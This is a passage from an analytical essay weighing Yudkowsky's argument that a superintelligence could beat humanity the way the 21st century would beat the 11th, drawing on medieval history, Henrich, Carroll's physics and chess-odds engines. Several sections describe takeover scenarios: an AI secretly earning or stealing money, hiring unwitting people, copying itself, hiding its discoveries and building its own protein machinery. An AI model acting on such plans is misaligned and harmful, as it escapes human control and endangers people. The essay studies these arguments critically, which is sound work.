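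The Aztecs lost even though, unlike the people in Yudkowsky's argument, they recognised the danger fairly well. They understood what the Spaniards' weapons did and found ways to make guns and horses less effective, but Townsend thinks the Spaniards were bound to win in the end, because ships kept bringing more men, horses and powder.

### Seeing a machine work

These cases count against a literal reading of Clarke's law. Liudprand, Tokitaka and the Aztec warriors all met machines they could not explain and treated them as man-made. The clearest talk of sorcery comes from writers such as William of Malmesbury, who were describing devices they had never seen. People also learned to use a machine, or to defend themselves against it, well before anyone could explain it.

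These cases are few, and the result is less surprising because the machines' owners were there to operate them or show them off. Anyone who watches a man load a tube, point it and fire it can tell that it is a tool. Observers also noticed the effects of all these machines, and they would have left no record of an effect they missed.

The missing knowledge was also modest. Liudprand needed to look behind the throne and the smiths needed a lesson in metalwork, whereas the reader in Baghdad would have needed new facts about nature. The history includes no example of medieval people studying the complete design of a device that depended on unknown physics, so it can neither confirm nor refute Yudkowsky's first premise. That premise still rests on the reconstruction of what people in 950 knew about heat.

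Suppose the traders had left Tokitaka only a drawing of the gun and sailed away without firing a shot. Someone who had never heard of gunpowder would have seen an iron pipe with one end blocked, a small hole in the side, a lead ball and a spoonful of black dust. Bunshi could compare the shape to nothing he knew, and it gives no hint that the ball will fly out and kill a deer. To predict that, a person would have to know what the dust does when it meets a flame, which the islanders learned from the first shot.

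## Whether greater intelligence made the gap between the centuries

The Portuguese traders at Tanegashima had guns and the islanders had none, but nobody attributes this to the traders having better brains. The difference between the tenth century and the twentieth is similar. Only about forty generations separate them, too few for evolution to have changed the human brain much. A newborn from Baghdad in 950, if raised in Chicago a thousand years later, could have become a refrigeration engineer. The centuries differed in the knowledge people inherited and in the instruments, schools and industries that let them use it and add to it.

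The twentieth century drew on far more thinking than the medieval period, although its thinkers were no better. The world's population grew from roughly 300 million in the year 1000 to six billion in 2000, and a much larger share of people could read by then.

The medieval example compares people who have certain facts with people who lack them, and the minds on both sides are equally capable. On its own, the example therefore can't support the second premise of Yudkowsky's argument, that a mind more capable than ours would acquire missing facts before we do.

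### The case that culture did the work

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance mainly to learning from each other over many generations. He cites an experiment in which chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half took the same tests. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, and were far ahead only at learning by watching someone else solve a problem.

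Henrich also describes European explorers who were stranded in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people had shown them. They did not copy the full preparation method, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1, and they wasted away even though they ate their fill. They were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but they lacked a method that no individual had worked out alone.

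The writer David Chapman applies this history to AI. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that important technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. The Industrial Revolution greatly increased human power, almost certainly without any rise in innate intelligence. Chapman concludes that nobody really knows what part intelligence plays in science and technology. He overstates the weakness of early humans, who before farming had controlled fire, settled most of the continents and probably helped wipe out many large animals. But he is right that human power grew fastest when human brains were hardly changing.

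The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal without escaping human control. According to a summary of the paper, they think human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence, and that "superintelligence" is an incoherent idea because it confuses capability with power. The distinction is useful, since an engineer of 1950 had much more power than a scholar of 950 but no more innate ability. However, Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence only by performance at cognitive tasks. That definition is about capability alone and seems coherent enough, though it leaves open how much power such capability would bring.

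### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered an argument of this kind in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, had written that civilisation, rather than individual brains, solves problems. He wrote that a gifted person 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and perhaps a single language of fewer than 5,000 words. He also argued that if brains were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have taken over the world.

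In his reply, Yudkowsky imagines sending the design of the air conditioner to 1517. He doesn't claim that people in 2017 had better brains, but he says that a "similar but much larger gap" separates humans from chimpanzees, whose brains do differ from ours. He reasons that if people with equal brains can differ this much in what they know, a better brain could produce an even larger difference.

He also explains why the careers of geniuses are weak evidence on this question. All humans have nearly the same brain, and John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, did not have one a hundred times larger than anybody else's. It would be a mistake to infer from the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket that no human could walk on the Moon. This is a good answer to Chollet's point about IQ, since the range of ability within a species doesn't set a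 limit for other kinds of mind.

It is a weaker answer to Henrich and Chapman. The medieval gap shows how much difference knowledge makes. To conclude that a better mind would open a larger gap, we also have to believe it would accumulate knowledge faster, and we need evidence for that from somewhere other than the Middle Ages.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The blog post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls it "pretty compelling", because humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and humans control the future of life on Earth, including that of chimpanzees. But power does not rise steadily with intelligence across animal species. Chimpanzees are smarter than most monkeys but have no comparable control over them. Our species is around 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time nobody farmed. This looks more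 like the effect of crossing a threshold, perhaps gaining the ability to preserve and improve on other people's discoveries, than like power increasing in step with intelligence.

The threshold still depends on the brain, since chimpanzees would never have developed farming, however long they had. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats the central issue as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more ability a mind gains by using what it has to improve itself. Brains take a lot of energy to grow and maintain, yet the fossil record shows that our ancestors' brains kept getting bigger for millions of years. Yudkowsky infers that increases in brain size were bringing increasing returns. Henrich explains the same growth by culture, because a larger brain is more useful when there is more to learn from other people.

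If Henrich is right that early humans were slow to become powerful because they had almost no knowledge to inherit, a machine that starts with most of what people have written need not face the same delay. A better learner might gain a great deal from that inheritance. The objection that medieval and modern people have the same brains therefore undermines the medieval example as evidence about intelligence, but it doesn't show that greater intelligence would make little difference.

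Yudkowsky's other evidence comes from games. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, he cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and passed the accumulated skill of human players in three days. He also takes world chess champion Garry Kasparov's win over thousands of opponents, who chose their moves together online, as a sign that people combine their brainpower very inefficiently. One game is weak evidence, and Kasparov later said that he had been reading his opponents' discussions. AlphaGo Zero is more impressive, but it could play millions of games inside a computer because the rules of Go are complete and easy to compute. People could learn how ether boils only by observing the physical world.

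### How far thinking can replace experiment

A machine's most obvious advantage would be speed. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a rough estimate. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If a machine needed a thousand successive switches to do the work of one firing, it could do the work of a million successive firings each second, which is 10,000 times as fast as the neuron. The page presents this as an illustration of what physics allows rather than a forecast, and the estimate leaves out the computation that decides whether a neuron fires.

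Thinking 10,000 times faster would not make all of science 10,000 times faster. Suppose a project would take people *N* years, of which a fraction *f* is thinking and the rest is waiting for experiments. If a machine thinks *s* times faster but has to wait just as long for each experiment, the project takes

*N* × [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*] years.

With *s* at 10,000, a thousand years of work would take about 500 years if half of it was thinking, 100 years if nine-tenths was, and ten years if 99% was. If all of it was thinking, the machine would finish in about five weeks. Nobody has measured the real share of thinking, and it would differ between subjects. A better mind might also need fewer experiments, or run many at once.

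In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could experiment only on computers, progress would speed up perhaps fifty times. By the formula, this implies that thinking makes up about 98% of the work. That may be reasonable for AI research, where people can often choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, but it would be a bold assumption about medicine, where a trial may have to follow patients for years.

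The history of the air conditioner gives some support to both sides. People in Baghdad in 950 could have tried Joseph Black's experiment with ice and hot water, but for eight hundred years nobody thought to ask where the heat went. A more intelligent person might have asked. The link between pressure and boiling point would have been harder to find by thinking, because nobody built a good vacuum pump until around 1650. Hindsight also exaggerates what a fast thinker could have done, because we know which experiment was worth doing. Someone in 950 would have had to choose it from a great many that led nowhere.

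Yudkowsky imagines a much more extreme case in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one every second. People treat the changes as a string of ones and zeros. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 changes, or about seven weeks. The sequence is a kind of picture, and another arrives every ten years. From the first two, physicists work out that the pictures show moving objects in a space with five dimensions. From the third, they learn how the objects accelerate, and they soon have a good partial theory of the aliens' physics.

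The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the slow, rather stupid aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might even guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

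The argument behind this is about information. On average, one binary digit of evidence can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty digits could therefore pick out one possibility from about a million equally likely ones, and a picture contains millions of digits. The basic laws of physics fit on a page or two, so a picture can hold far more information than someone would need to choose between rival sets of laws.

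A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that data can have room for the information without containing it. A camera produces as many digits with the lens cap on as with it off. A machine could learn a lot from the first few frames of the apple, including that objects exist in three dimensions and accelerate as they fall. After that, each new frame would mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed.

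Gravity between ordinary objects is also far too weak for a webcam to detect. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. With nothing else acting on them, each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. titotal's figure for this movement is about ten times too small, but the error doesn't affect the argument. A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder. A machine watching both apples fall would see them drop side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's idea that all masses attract. To explain the fall using Newton's theory, the machine would have to assume there was an unseen object around 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple.

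Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the 1790s with heavy lead balls and a delicate balance, shielded from draughts. The evidence that favours Einstein over Newton is even harder to obtain. It includes a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers found in observations covering many decades. Finally, titotal reveals that the apple and the grass in the essay's pictures are computer graphics, made by programs that contain no theory of gravity.

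Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says the machine would have relativity among its hypotheses, and titotal mostly shows that it would have no good reason to believe the theory. The machine might well think of it, because one of titotal's rival explanations for the falling apple is that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Einstein began his path to general relativity by noticing that someone in a closed room could not tell that situation from gravity. But having the right law among its hypotheses is much less useful to an agent than knowing which one is right, especially if its plan has to work the first time.

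Experiments also matter more at the end of the story than in its moral. The humans persuade the aliens to give them internet access, read a handful of alien physics papers and learn "far more from their experiments than they had". They then send instructions to alien laboratories and trick somebody into mixing the vials that arrive in the post. All this takes three alien days, or half a billion years for the humans. If the aliens' days are like ours, the humans think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. If they thought only 10,000 times faster, three days would give them 82 years.

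Researchers have started to test how well existing AI systems infer laws from observations. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to predict the motion of simulated planets that obey Newton's laws. The network predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it a little further on examples that gave the force of gravity at points along an orbit. If it had already worked out Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples. Instead it predicted the forces badly, and the formula that best fitted its answers looked nothing like Newton's and changed from one group of solar systems to another. Like Kepler, the network could describe orbits, but it had not found the law Newton used to explain them. The result shows that a system can predict observations well without finding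 the law behind them, but it sets no limit on better systems, because this network was small and had learned only about orbits.

Other researchers have tried to put a language model in the position of a scientist from the past. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in February 2026 training a model only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. An independent researcher trained a model on text written before 1900 and gave it descriptions of puzzling experiments. When told about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's explanation, but the model did not develop the idea and mostly imitated the phrasing of old books.

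Such tests are hard to run fairly. 张 reports that another model, with a supposed cut-off of 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks several historical models against 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and finds that they generally keep to their cut-off dates, though the check cannot rule out leaks. A weak model that has learned little about its own period will also appear to show no knowledge of the future. Far less text survives from before 1900 than current models learn from, so the failures so far may be due more to the scarcity of old text than to the limits of machine thought.

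Mathematics is a better test of what thinking alone can do, because a mathematician needs no laboratory. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made eighty years earlier. As 张 reports, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiment, called this a genuine conceptual advance, although the AI built on ideas already in the literature. People had eighty years and all the facts they needed to do the same, so in subjects like this the second premise no longer depends on an analogy.

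### Queen Victoria's television

Even a mind with unlimited funds and a clear goal may lack the science it needs. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), Carl Sagan imagines Queen Victoria in 1860 paying the best scientists and engineers of the day to build a machine that would carry her voice, along with moving pictures of the empire's glory, into every home in the kingdom. Sagan thinks they would have produced some useful gadgets but failed to build the machine, because the physics behind radio and television was not yet known. James Clerk Maxwell discovered it while trying to understand electricity and magnetism, and he had no interest in broadcasting.

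Sagan was defending research that has no practical aim, but Yudkowsky's argument depends on why the physics did not exist. Some of it could have been worked out from measurements already made. In 1856, Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had published the electrical measurement that Maxwell used within a few years to argue that light is an electromagnetic wave. A better theorist working for the queen could have done this in 1860 and gone on to predict radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz first produced in the late 1880s. But the kind of television people later bought also needs a beam of electrons, and physicists did not identify the electron until 1897, after years of work with better vacuum pumps. Greater intelligence would probably have brought the queen radio much sooner, but it is harder to say how much time it would have saved on television.

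### Knowledge without industry

In a 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky compared a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century". He made a similar comparison in a forum comment on *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, a post that used chess programs to argue that superintelligence would be less alien than people fear. He wrote that twenty-first-century Russia could easily defeat the whole eleventh-century world with tanks and, if necessary, nuclear weapons, even though both populations belong to the same species.

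Another reader objected that this is obvious only because Russia brings its economy along. The reader suggested that 200 people with modern knowledge but no equipment would be much less certain to defeat the eleventh century.

They could tell people to boil drinking water, and they could probably build a printing press. With some trial and error they might make gunpowder, whose ingredients were available in parts of the eleventh-century world. An air conditioner would take longer. Evans's version needs ether, a good pump and joints that do not leak, so they would first have to teach chemists and metalworkers. They could not make a computer chip in their lifetimes, because the machines that make chips depend on thousands of other industries. All this time they would depend for food and protection on people who had no particular reason to believe them.

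The science-fiction writer Poul Anderson described a similar failure in "The Man Who Came Early" (1956), in which a storm throws an American soldier from modern Iceland back to the tenth century. He has studied engineering but is hopeless at the forge because he has never worked with such tools. He proposes better ships, but his host explains that sailors there have to drag their boats up the beach, which the soldier's design would not allow. His pistol works well until the bullets run out. He also gets into deadly trouble because he does not know the local law on killings. Anderson chose what happens, but the soldier's difficulties are believable. The Icelanders know things about their world that he does not, and some of these matter more than what he knows.

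In a more recent fable from an online forum, a medieval scholar suddenly knows everything, and his king keeps him under guard. A merchant asks him for a medicine and gets one that works. Encouraged, the merchant hires thousands of workers to build a city of the future under the scholar's direction. In one ending, parts they make in spring have decayed by autumn, new workers need years to understand what the old ones were doing, and the scholar dies before the city is finished. A reader replied that the medicine and other standalone inventions would have spread anyway and gradually made everyone richer. That seems right, and it suggests that an adviser's knowledge is most useful when it depends least on the surrounding industry.

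Unlike the soldier, an AI would begin in a world that already has chip factories, chemical suppliers and laboratories that take orders by email. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky asks why such a mind couldn't learn from the whole internet or make a fortune on the stock market. Like the humans in *That Alien Message*, the AI could earn or steal money and pay people who do not know whom they are working for. It could also copy itself, whereas 200 stranded people could not quickly increase their number.

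The comparison with Russia is still too generous to the AI in one respect, because Russia already has its tanks. An AI that invented something a century ahead of current industry would need parts that nobody yet makes, and the machines to make those parts. According to the post about chess programs, an AI trying to build a fusion power plant would start from known methods, run imperfect simulations and then choose experiments, much as people do but more efficiently. Yudkowsky thinks there may be a shortcut through biology. An AI that could design proteins to order might use them to build its own tiny machinery and soon stop depending on human industry. Whether this shortcut exists depends on chemistry, so the medieval comparison cannot settle it.

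Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish the invention of a method from the products people build with it and from the slower adoption of those products by everyone else. His argument applies best to ordinary businesses, which have to retrain staff and satisfy regulators. An AI acting secretly for its own ends would not need a whole economy to adopt its invention, and might need only one laboratory to follow its instructions.

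### Which gap to compare

Yudkowsky usually compares periods about a thousand years apart, but the same reasoning gives different results with other pairs.

| Comparison | Same kind of brain? | What the earlier or less able side would fail to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 and 2000 | Yes | Air conditioners, nuclear reactors, computer chips and much else |
| 1900 and 1950 | Yes | Nuclear reactors and transistors, but not air conditioners |
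| 1950 and 2000 | Yes | Very little that depends on new physics, and somewhat more in biology |
| Chimpanzee and human | No | Almost everything, even after teaching |

The technology of 1950 would have confused physicists of 1900 much more than the technology of 2000 would have confused physicists of 1950. The laser, for example, was invented after 1950 but relies on an effect that Einstein described in 1917. How strange a later technology looks therefore depends less on the number of years that have passed than on whether people discovered new kinds of facts in between.

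One way to justify a choice of gap is to estimate how far ahead an AI would get. If it did research *s* times faster than people for *t* years, its lead would be (*s* − 1) × *t* years of human work. At fifty times human speed, which was Yudkowsky's guess for sped-up AI researchers, it would gain a lead of 49 years in one year, roughly the distance from 1900 to 1950. It would need about twenty years to get a thousand years ahead. People would learn from anything it published or sold, so it would have to keep most of its discoveries to itself to gain such a lead.

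Even this depends on which fifty years we use as the standard. Chollet argued that physics did not advance faster between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half-century, despite having many more researchers. According to MIRI's text, Yudkowsky broadly agreed and mainly blamed human bureaucracy, which a single well-organised mind would avoid. If he is right, the years from 1900 to 1950 are the better guide, and might even be too low a standard. But he also allowed that we may be running out of physics to discover. In that case, an AI could do fifty years of work in one and still produce few machines that depend on physical laws we do not know.

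The chimpanzee comparison requires a different justification. Speed alone is not enough, since a chimpanzee that thought 10,000 times faster would still not understand a compressor. Anyone who prefers this comparison has to show that an AI would have kinds of ideas that human brains could not understand, however long people studied them. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website makes a more modest argument, that a small advantage in science or planning can be enough to win, as it was for the Spanish conquistadors. Their brains were no different in size or structure from those of the people they defeated, and they did not have a thousand-year lead.

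## How much about the world is still unknown to us

If later technology looks strange mainly because people have since discovered new kinds of facts, the air-conditioner analogy depends on how many such facts are still undiscovered. The third premise of Yudkowsky's argument is that some remain in the domains that matter to us. That could be true of human psychology but false of particle physics, so we have to examine each subject separately.

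### Are we the first generation with the true laws?

On the page that defines strong uncontainability, Yudkowsky argues that people in the tenth century could not have predicted the limits on what people in the twentieth could do. He asks what makes us think we are the first generation to have the true laws of the universe. Clarke's scientist of 1890 was wrongly certain that he knew every possible source of energy.

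The 2019 Computational Complexity blog post *Physics of Everday Life* uses the same reasoning against the physicist Sean Carroll, who thinks we completely know the laws of physics underlying everyday life. It suggests that leading thinkers would have said this at many points in history, including in ancient Greece and after Newton.

The record is weaker evidence than it looks, because past physicists had good reason to doubt that they were finished. Frank Wilczek points out in *Future Summary* (2001) that classical physics could not address what matter is or why it is that way. A physicist in 1900 could not explain how the Sun had shone for as long as geologists believed, or why hot sodium glows yellow. Those gaps concerned things people could see in ordinary life, while the clearest gaps in fundamental physics today, such as dark matter, concern galaxies and the early universe.

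### Carroll's case that everyday physics is complete

Carroll made his claim for general readers in *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010) and defended it in detail in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). He means the laws of the Core Theory, Wilczek's name for the standard theory of particles combined with Einstein's theory of gravity. The claim does not cover extreme conditions such as those near black holes.

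He answers the argument from history by saying that the Core Theory is a different kind of theory from Newton's. Nothing in Newton's law of gravity showed where it would fail. It might have failed at high speeds, at great distances or where gravity is strong, and only observation could show which. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, which means it describes particles below some chosen energy, and whatever happens above that energy hardly affects them. If experiments have confirmed the theory up to that energy, physicists can expect it to hold at lower energies even in situations nobody has tested.

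Carroll compares the energies that experiments have explored with those of ordinary processes. The unit is the electronvolt (eV), the energy an electron gains when one volt accelerates it.

| Process | Energy per particle |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 eV |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 eV |
| Fusion of two heavy forms of hydrogen | 18 million eV |
| Carroll's generous upper limit for everyday life | 1 billion eV |
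| Collisions that accelerators have thoroughly explored | 100 billion eV |

The theory could still be wrong about everyday life if known particles behave slightly differently from what it predicts, or if there are particles and forces that nobody has found. Carroll expects any correction to the behavior of known particles to shrink at least in proportion to a particle's energy divided by the highest energy tested. For a chemical reaction at 10 eV, that ratio is one in ten billion.

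Any particle that interacts with electrons should also appear when electrons collide with their antiparticles. Experiments at the CERN laboratory near Geneva measured the number of kinds of neutrino-like particle as 2.984, with an uncertainty of 0.008, and physicists already know of three. This rules out another particle lighter than about 40 billion eV that interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, only about one hits anything. Heavier particles might exist, but astronomical measurements limit them to a few per litre of space. Any new force that acts over more than a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity.

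Carroll admits some loopholes, such as a force that depends on how particles are arranged, so that a brain produces it but the same particles in a cantaloupe do not. He sees little reason to believe in such a force. The physicist Don Page is less sure. In *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), he writes that we have virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes the physics of conscious beings. He is right that nobody has followed every particle in a working brain, but nobody has done this for a working refrigerator either, and brains contain the same kinds of atoms as everything else.

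Carroll's argument seems stronger than the argument from history, at least for the laws that govern particles in ordinary conditions. Wilczek agrees. His *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) says that physicists have tested the Core Theory far more accurately, and under far more extreme conditions, than chemistry, biology or engineering requires, and that the theory's core will survive later additions.

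Carroll thinks the pion, discovered in 1947, was arguably the last discovery in fundamental physics to be used in technology. He expects that any undiscovered particle would either require a multi-billion-dollar accelerator to produce and decay almost immediately, or interact too weakly to be useful. A superintelligence might therefore discover a new particle, but it probably could not use it to build a weapon.

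### Known laws with unknown consequences

Carroll's argument hardly affects the air-conditioner analogy, because none of the facts unknown in Baghdad was a fundamental law in his sense. Latent heat and the link between pressure and boiling point result from how electrons and nuclei attract and repel each other in large quantities of matter. Learning only the equations of the Core Theory would not have helped the reader in Baghdad understand the drawing.

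Carroll accepts this and says it would be ludicrous to claim that we have the correct theory of higher levels. He adds that knowing about atoms does not help much with psychology or economics. Wilczek says that even in physics and chemistry, people can calculate numerical results directly from the fundamental laws only in special, simple cases.

One reason is the amount of calculation. In quantum mechanics, a complete description of *n* particles that can each be in two states generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. Ten particles need 1,024 numbers, and three hundred need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations and have to check by experiment where these work.

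Much is also unknown because there are so many things somebody could build. A protein is a chain of smaller units, which in living things come in 20 standard kinds. A fairly short chain of 100 units can therefore have 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, sequences. The laws of physics apply to all of them, but nobody can test more than a tiny fraction to see which do something useful or dangerous.

People have often been surprised by consequences of laws they already knew. Physicists had known the equations for electrons for sixty years when they discovered, in 1986, that some ceramics lose all electrical resistance at temperatures most experts had thought too high. The purest examples come from mathematics, such as the Erdős conjecture that an AI disproved.

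A superintelligence could not examine 10¹³⁰ proteins either, so it would need good approximations or many experiments. But a problem that is intractable in the worst case can be much easier in the cases that matter. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. He says this objection has become less common since Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to do it well. AlphaFold 2 supports both sides, because it found a shortcut that people had missed but learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that people had determined by experiment.

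### What we can still rule out

Yudkowsky's page gives two examples of knowledge that does set limits. One is that no agent, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold using non-radioactive chemicals. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, but chemical reactions only rearrange the electrons around the nucleus. That takes a few electronvolts, while removing a single proton from a lead nucleus takes about eight million.

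This limit applies to a method rather than a result. Physicists have turned tiny amounts of lead into gold in particle accelerators, so a critic of alchemy who said nobody could ever do this would have been wrong. Clarke's scientist of 1890 made the same mistake about uranium.

The other example uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. If ships could travel faster than light to places nobody had visited before, civilisations in distant galaxies would have had time to reach us, which would make their absence harder to explain. Their absence is therefore evidence against such travel, though Yudkowsky calls it weak.

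To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that no other civilisation exists. If others do exist, suppose the chance that none has reached us is 50% if faster-than-light travel is impossible and 5% if it is possible. The overall chance of seeing nobody is then 75% if it is impossible and 52.5% if it is possible. Seeing nobody therefore reduces the odds that faster-than-light travel is possible by only 30%, because we would also see nobody if we were alone.

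Ted Sanders relies on limits of this kind in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, his post about chess programs. A superintelligence would have to get its energy from the Sun, the Earth or the Moon, and any heat engine it built would obey Carnot's limit on efficiency. Sanders concludes that its power stations would probably be of a kind people had at least considered. If asked to make more paperclips, he expects, it would give advice about good equipment and cheap metal, much as a management consultant might.

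This is plausible for power stations, which engineers have studied for two centuries, but it does not follow from physical limits in general. If people in Baghdad had known Carnot's limit, they would have known the best performance any cooling machine could achieve, but not how to build one. One of Sanders's readers objected that life is made of molecular machinery, so a mind trying to make paperclips would have little reason to stick to ordinary factories.

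### From noughts and crosses to the physical world

Yudkowsky calls a domain rich if we cannot search it fully and cannot easily use its known rules to rule out outcomes. The table applies both conditions to his examples.

| Domain | Can we find all the best strategies? | Do the known rules firmly limit what can happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses on paper | Yes | Yes |
| Chess on the board | No | Often, for example a lone king cannot win |
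| Go on the board | No | Yes, but they settle fewer positions in practice |
| Noughts and crosses against a person in a room | No | Only loosely |
| The human brain | No | Only loosely |
| The internet | No | Only loosely |
| The physical world | No | In some cases, such as lead and gold |

Chess meets the first condition, but its rules are complete, so a chess player never encounters the equivalent of latent heat. The air conditioner depends on the second condition, because people in Baghdad did not know everything a sealed pipe could do.

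Yudkowsky thinks that almost all real-world domains are rich, because most things in the world affect many others. He therefore thinks people should assign at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable if it has more options than a machine that only reports whether theorems have proofs. He doesn't derive this figure, so it is best read as a statement of how cautious he wants people to be.

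### Sanders and Yudkowsky on chess

Sanders's main evidence is the self-taught chess program AlphaZero, which overtook Stockfish, then the strongest program, after less than a day of training. Sanders would bet his life savings that AlphaZero could win 100 games against all the world's grandmasters together before they won one. But its play mostly agreed with human theory. It rediscovered openings that people had used for centuries, and researchers who looked inside its neural network found human concepts such as the balance of pieces, along with many quantities they could not interpret.

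Experts understand most of its moves well enough to explain why a move is among the best candidates, though not always why it beats the others. According to Sanders, players learned from it to advance the pawns at the edge of the board a little more often and to worry less about sacrificing pawns, but they did not learn any secret way to win.

Sanders also argues that AlphaZero could not have overcome a large disadvantage. He puts its strength at about 3,500 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and reckons that a missing queen would cost it about 2,000 points. That leaves 1,500, against 2,500 for a grandmaster. The standard formula for a player's expected share of the points is

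1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where *D* is the player's lead in rating. With a lead of 1,000, the grandmaster should take about 99.7% of the points.

Yudkowsky replied under the post that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in complicated, poorly known domains than in chess. No superintelligence can beat a short computer program at tic-tac-toe, and he places chess "most of the way toward Tic-Tac-Toe" on the range from that game to a modern army fighting an eleventh-century one. If he is right, we can infer little from AlphaZero's familiar style about what a superior mind would do in biology or politics.

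Another reader doubted this, arguing that extra intelligence might stop being useful sooner in a more complicated domain, which would leave weaker minds at less of a disadvantage. Weather is a possible example, since small errors grow until nobody can forecast a particular day months ahead. Complexity therefore favours the stronger mind only if it can find patterns that the weaker one misses.

### What Go and the missing queen have shown

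Go gives some support to Yudkowsky. One of Sanders's readers pointed out that the best Go programs play openings that people did not use in 2015, including some that experts had thought were bad. An example is the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player puts a stone deep in a corner where the opponent has already started to build. Human players have since adopted these openings. So the programs departed further from human theory in the game with more possibilities.

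The same reader noted that people can still beat Go programs with a large enough handicap. People have also beaten top programs without a handicap, by copying the style of another program that researchers had trained to exploit the top programs' weaknesses. So a program can be superhuman on average and still have a flaw that a person can exploit once somebody else has found it. The trend from noughts and crosses through chess to Go favors Yudkowsky's view, but it covers only three games, and players know the complete rules of all of them.

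Sanders's claim about the queen has since been tested directly. Volunteers adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, to play people while starting with fewer pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that these bots had played over a million games by December 2025, and that they had beaten grandmasters by significant margins in rapid chess while starting without a rook. In blitz, where players have only a few minutes each, a person needed to be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against Leela playing without a queen.

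If that strength is about 2,400, Sanders's estimate of 1,500 was about 900 points too low for blitz. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would expect to score about 64% against a 2,400-rated opponent, compared with 99.7% against one rated 1,500. In another blitz challenge, Leela gave up its queen for only a knight. Several International Masters and a grandmaster played on the first day, and Leela Chess Zero's *leela odds challenges on lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% against these strong players after 300 games.

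The project's report suggests that odds widen the gap between blitz and slow chess, and people do better when they have longer to think. A grandmaster with two hours might still easily beat Leela playing without a queen, so this doesn't show that a missing queen hardly matters.

How the bots learned to do this matters more for Yudkowsky's argument. A forum discussion, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, explains that developers trained them against programs that simulate fallible human players, a master for queen odds and a grandmaster for smaller odds. A side without its queen loses against perfect play, so an engine designed for perfect opponents has no useful basis for choosing a move. An engine designed for human opponents can keep the position complicated until they make a mistake. The improvement came from modelling the opponent, whereas Sanders was calculating the strength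 of the pieces.

### The human mind as a rich domain

In item 36 of his 2022 list, Yudkowsky applies the air-conditioner analogy to human minds. He calls them very poorly understood and mentions optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania and the afterimages from strong light. In a domain like this, he expects a superintelligence to defeat people with the same kind of "magic" as the air conditioner.

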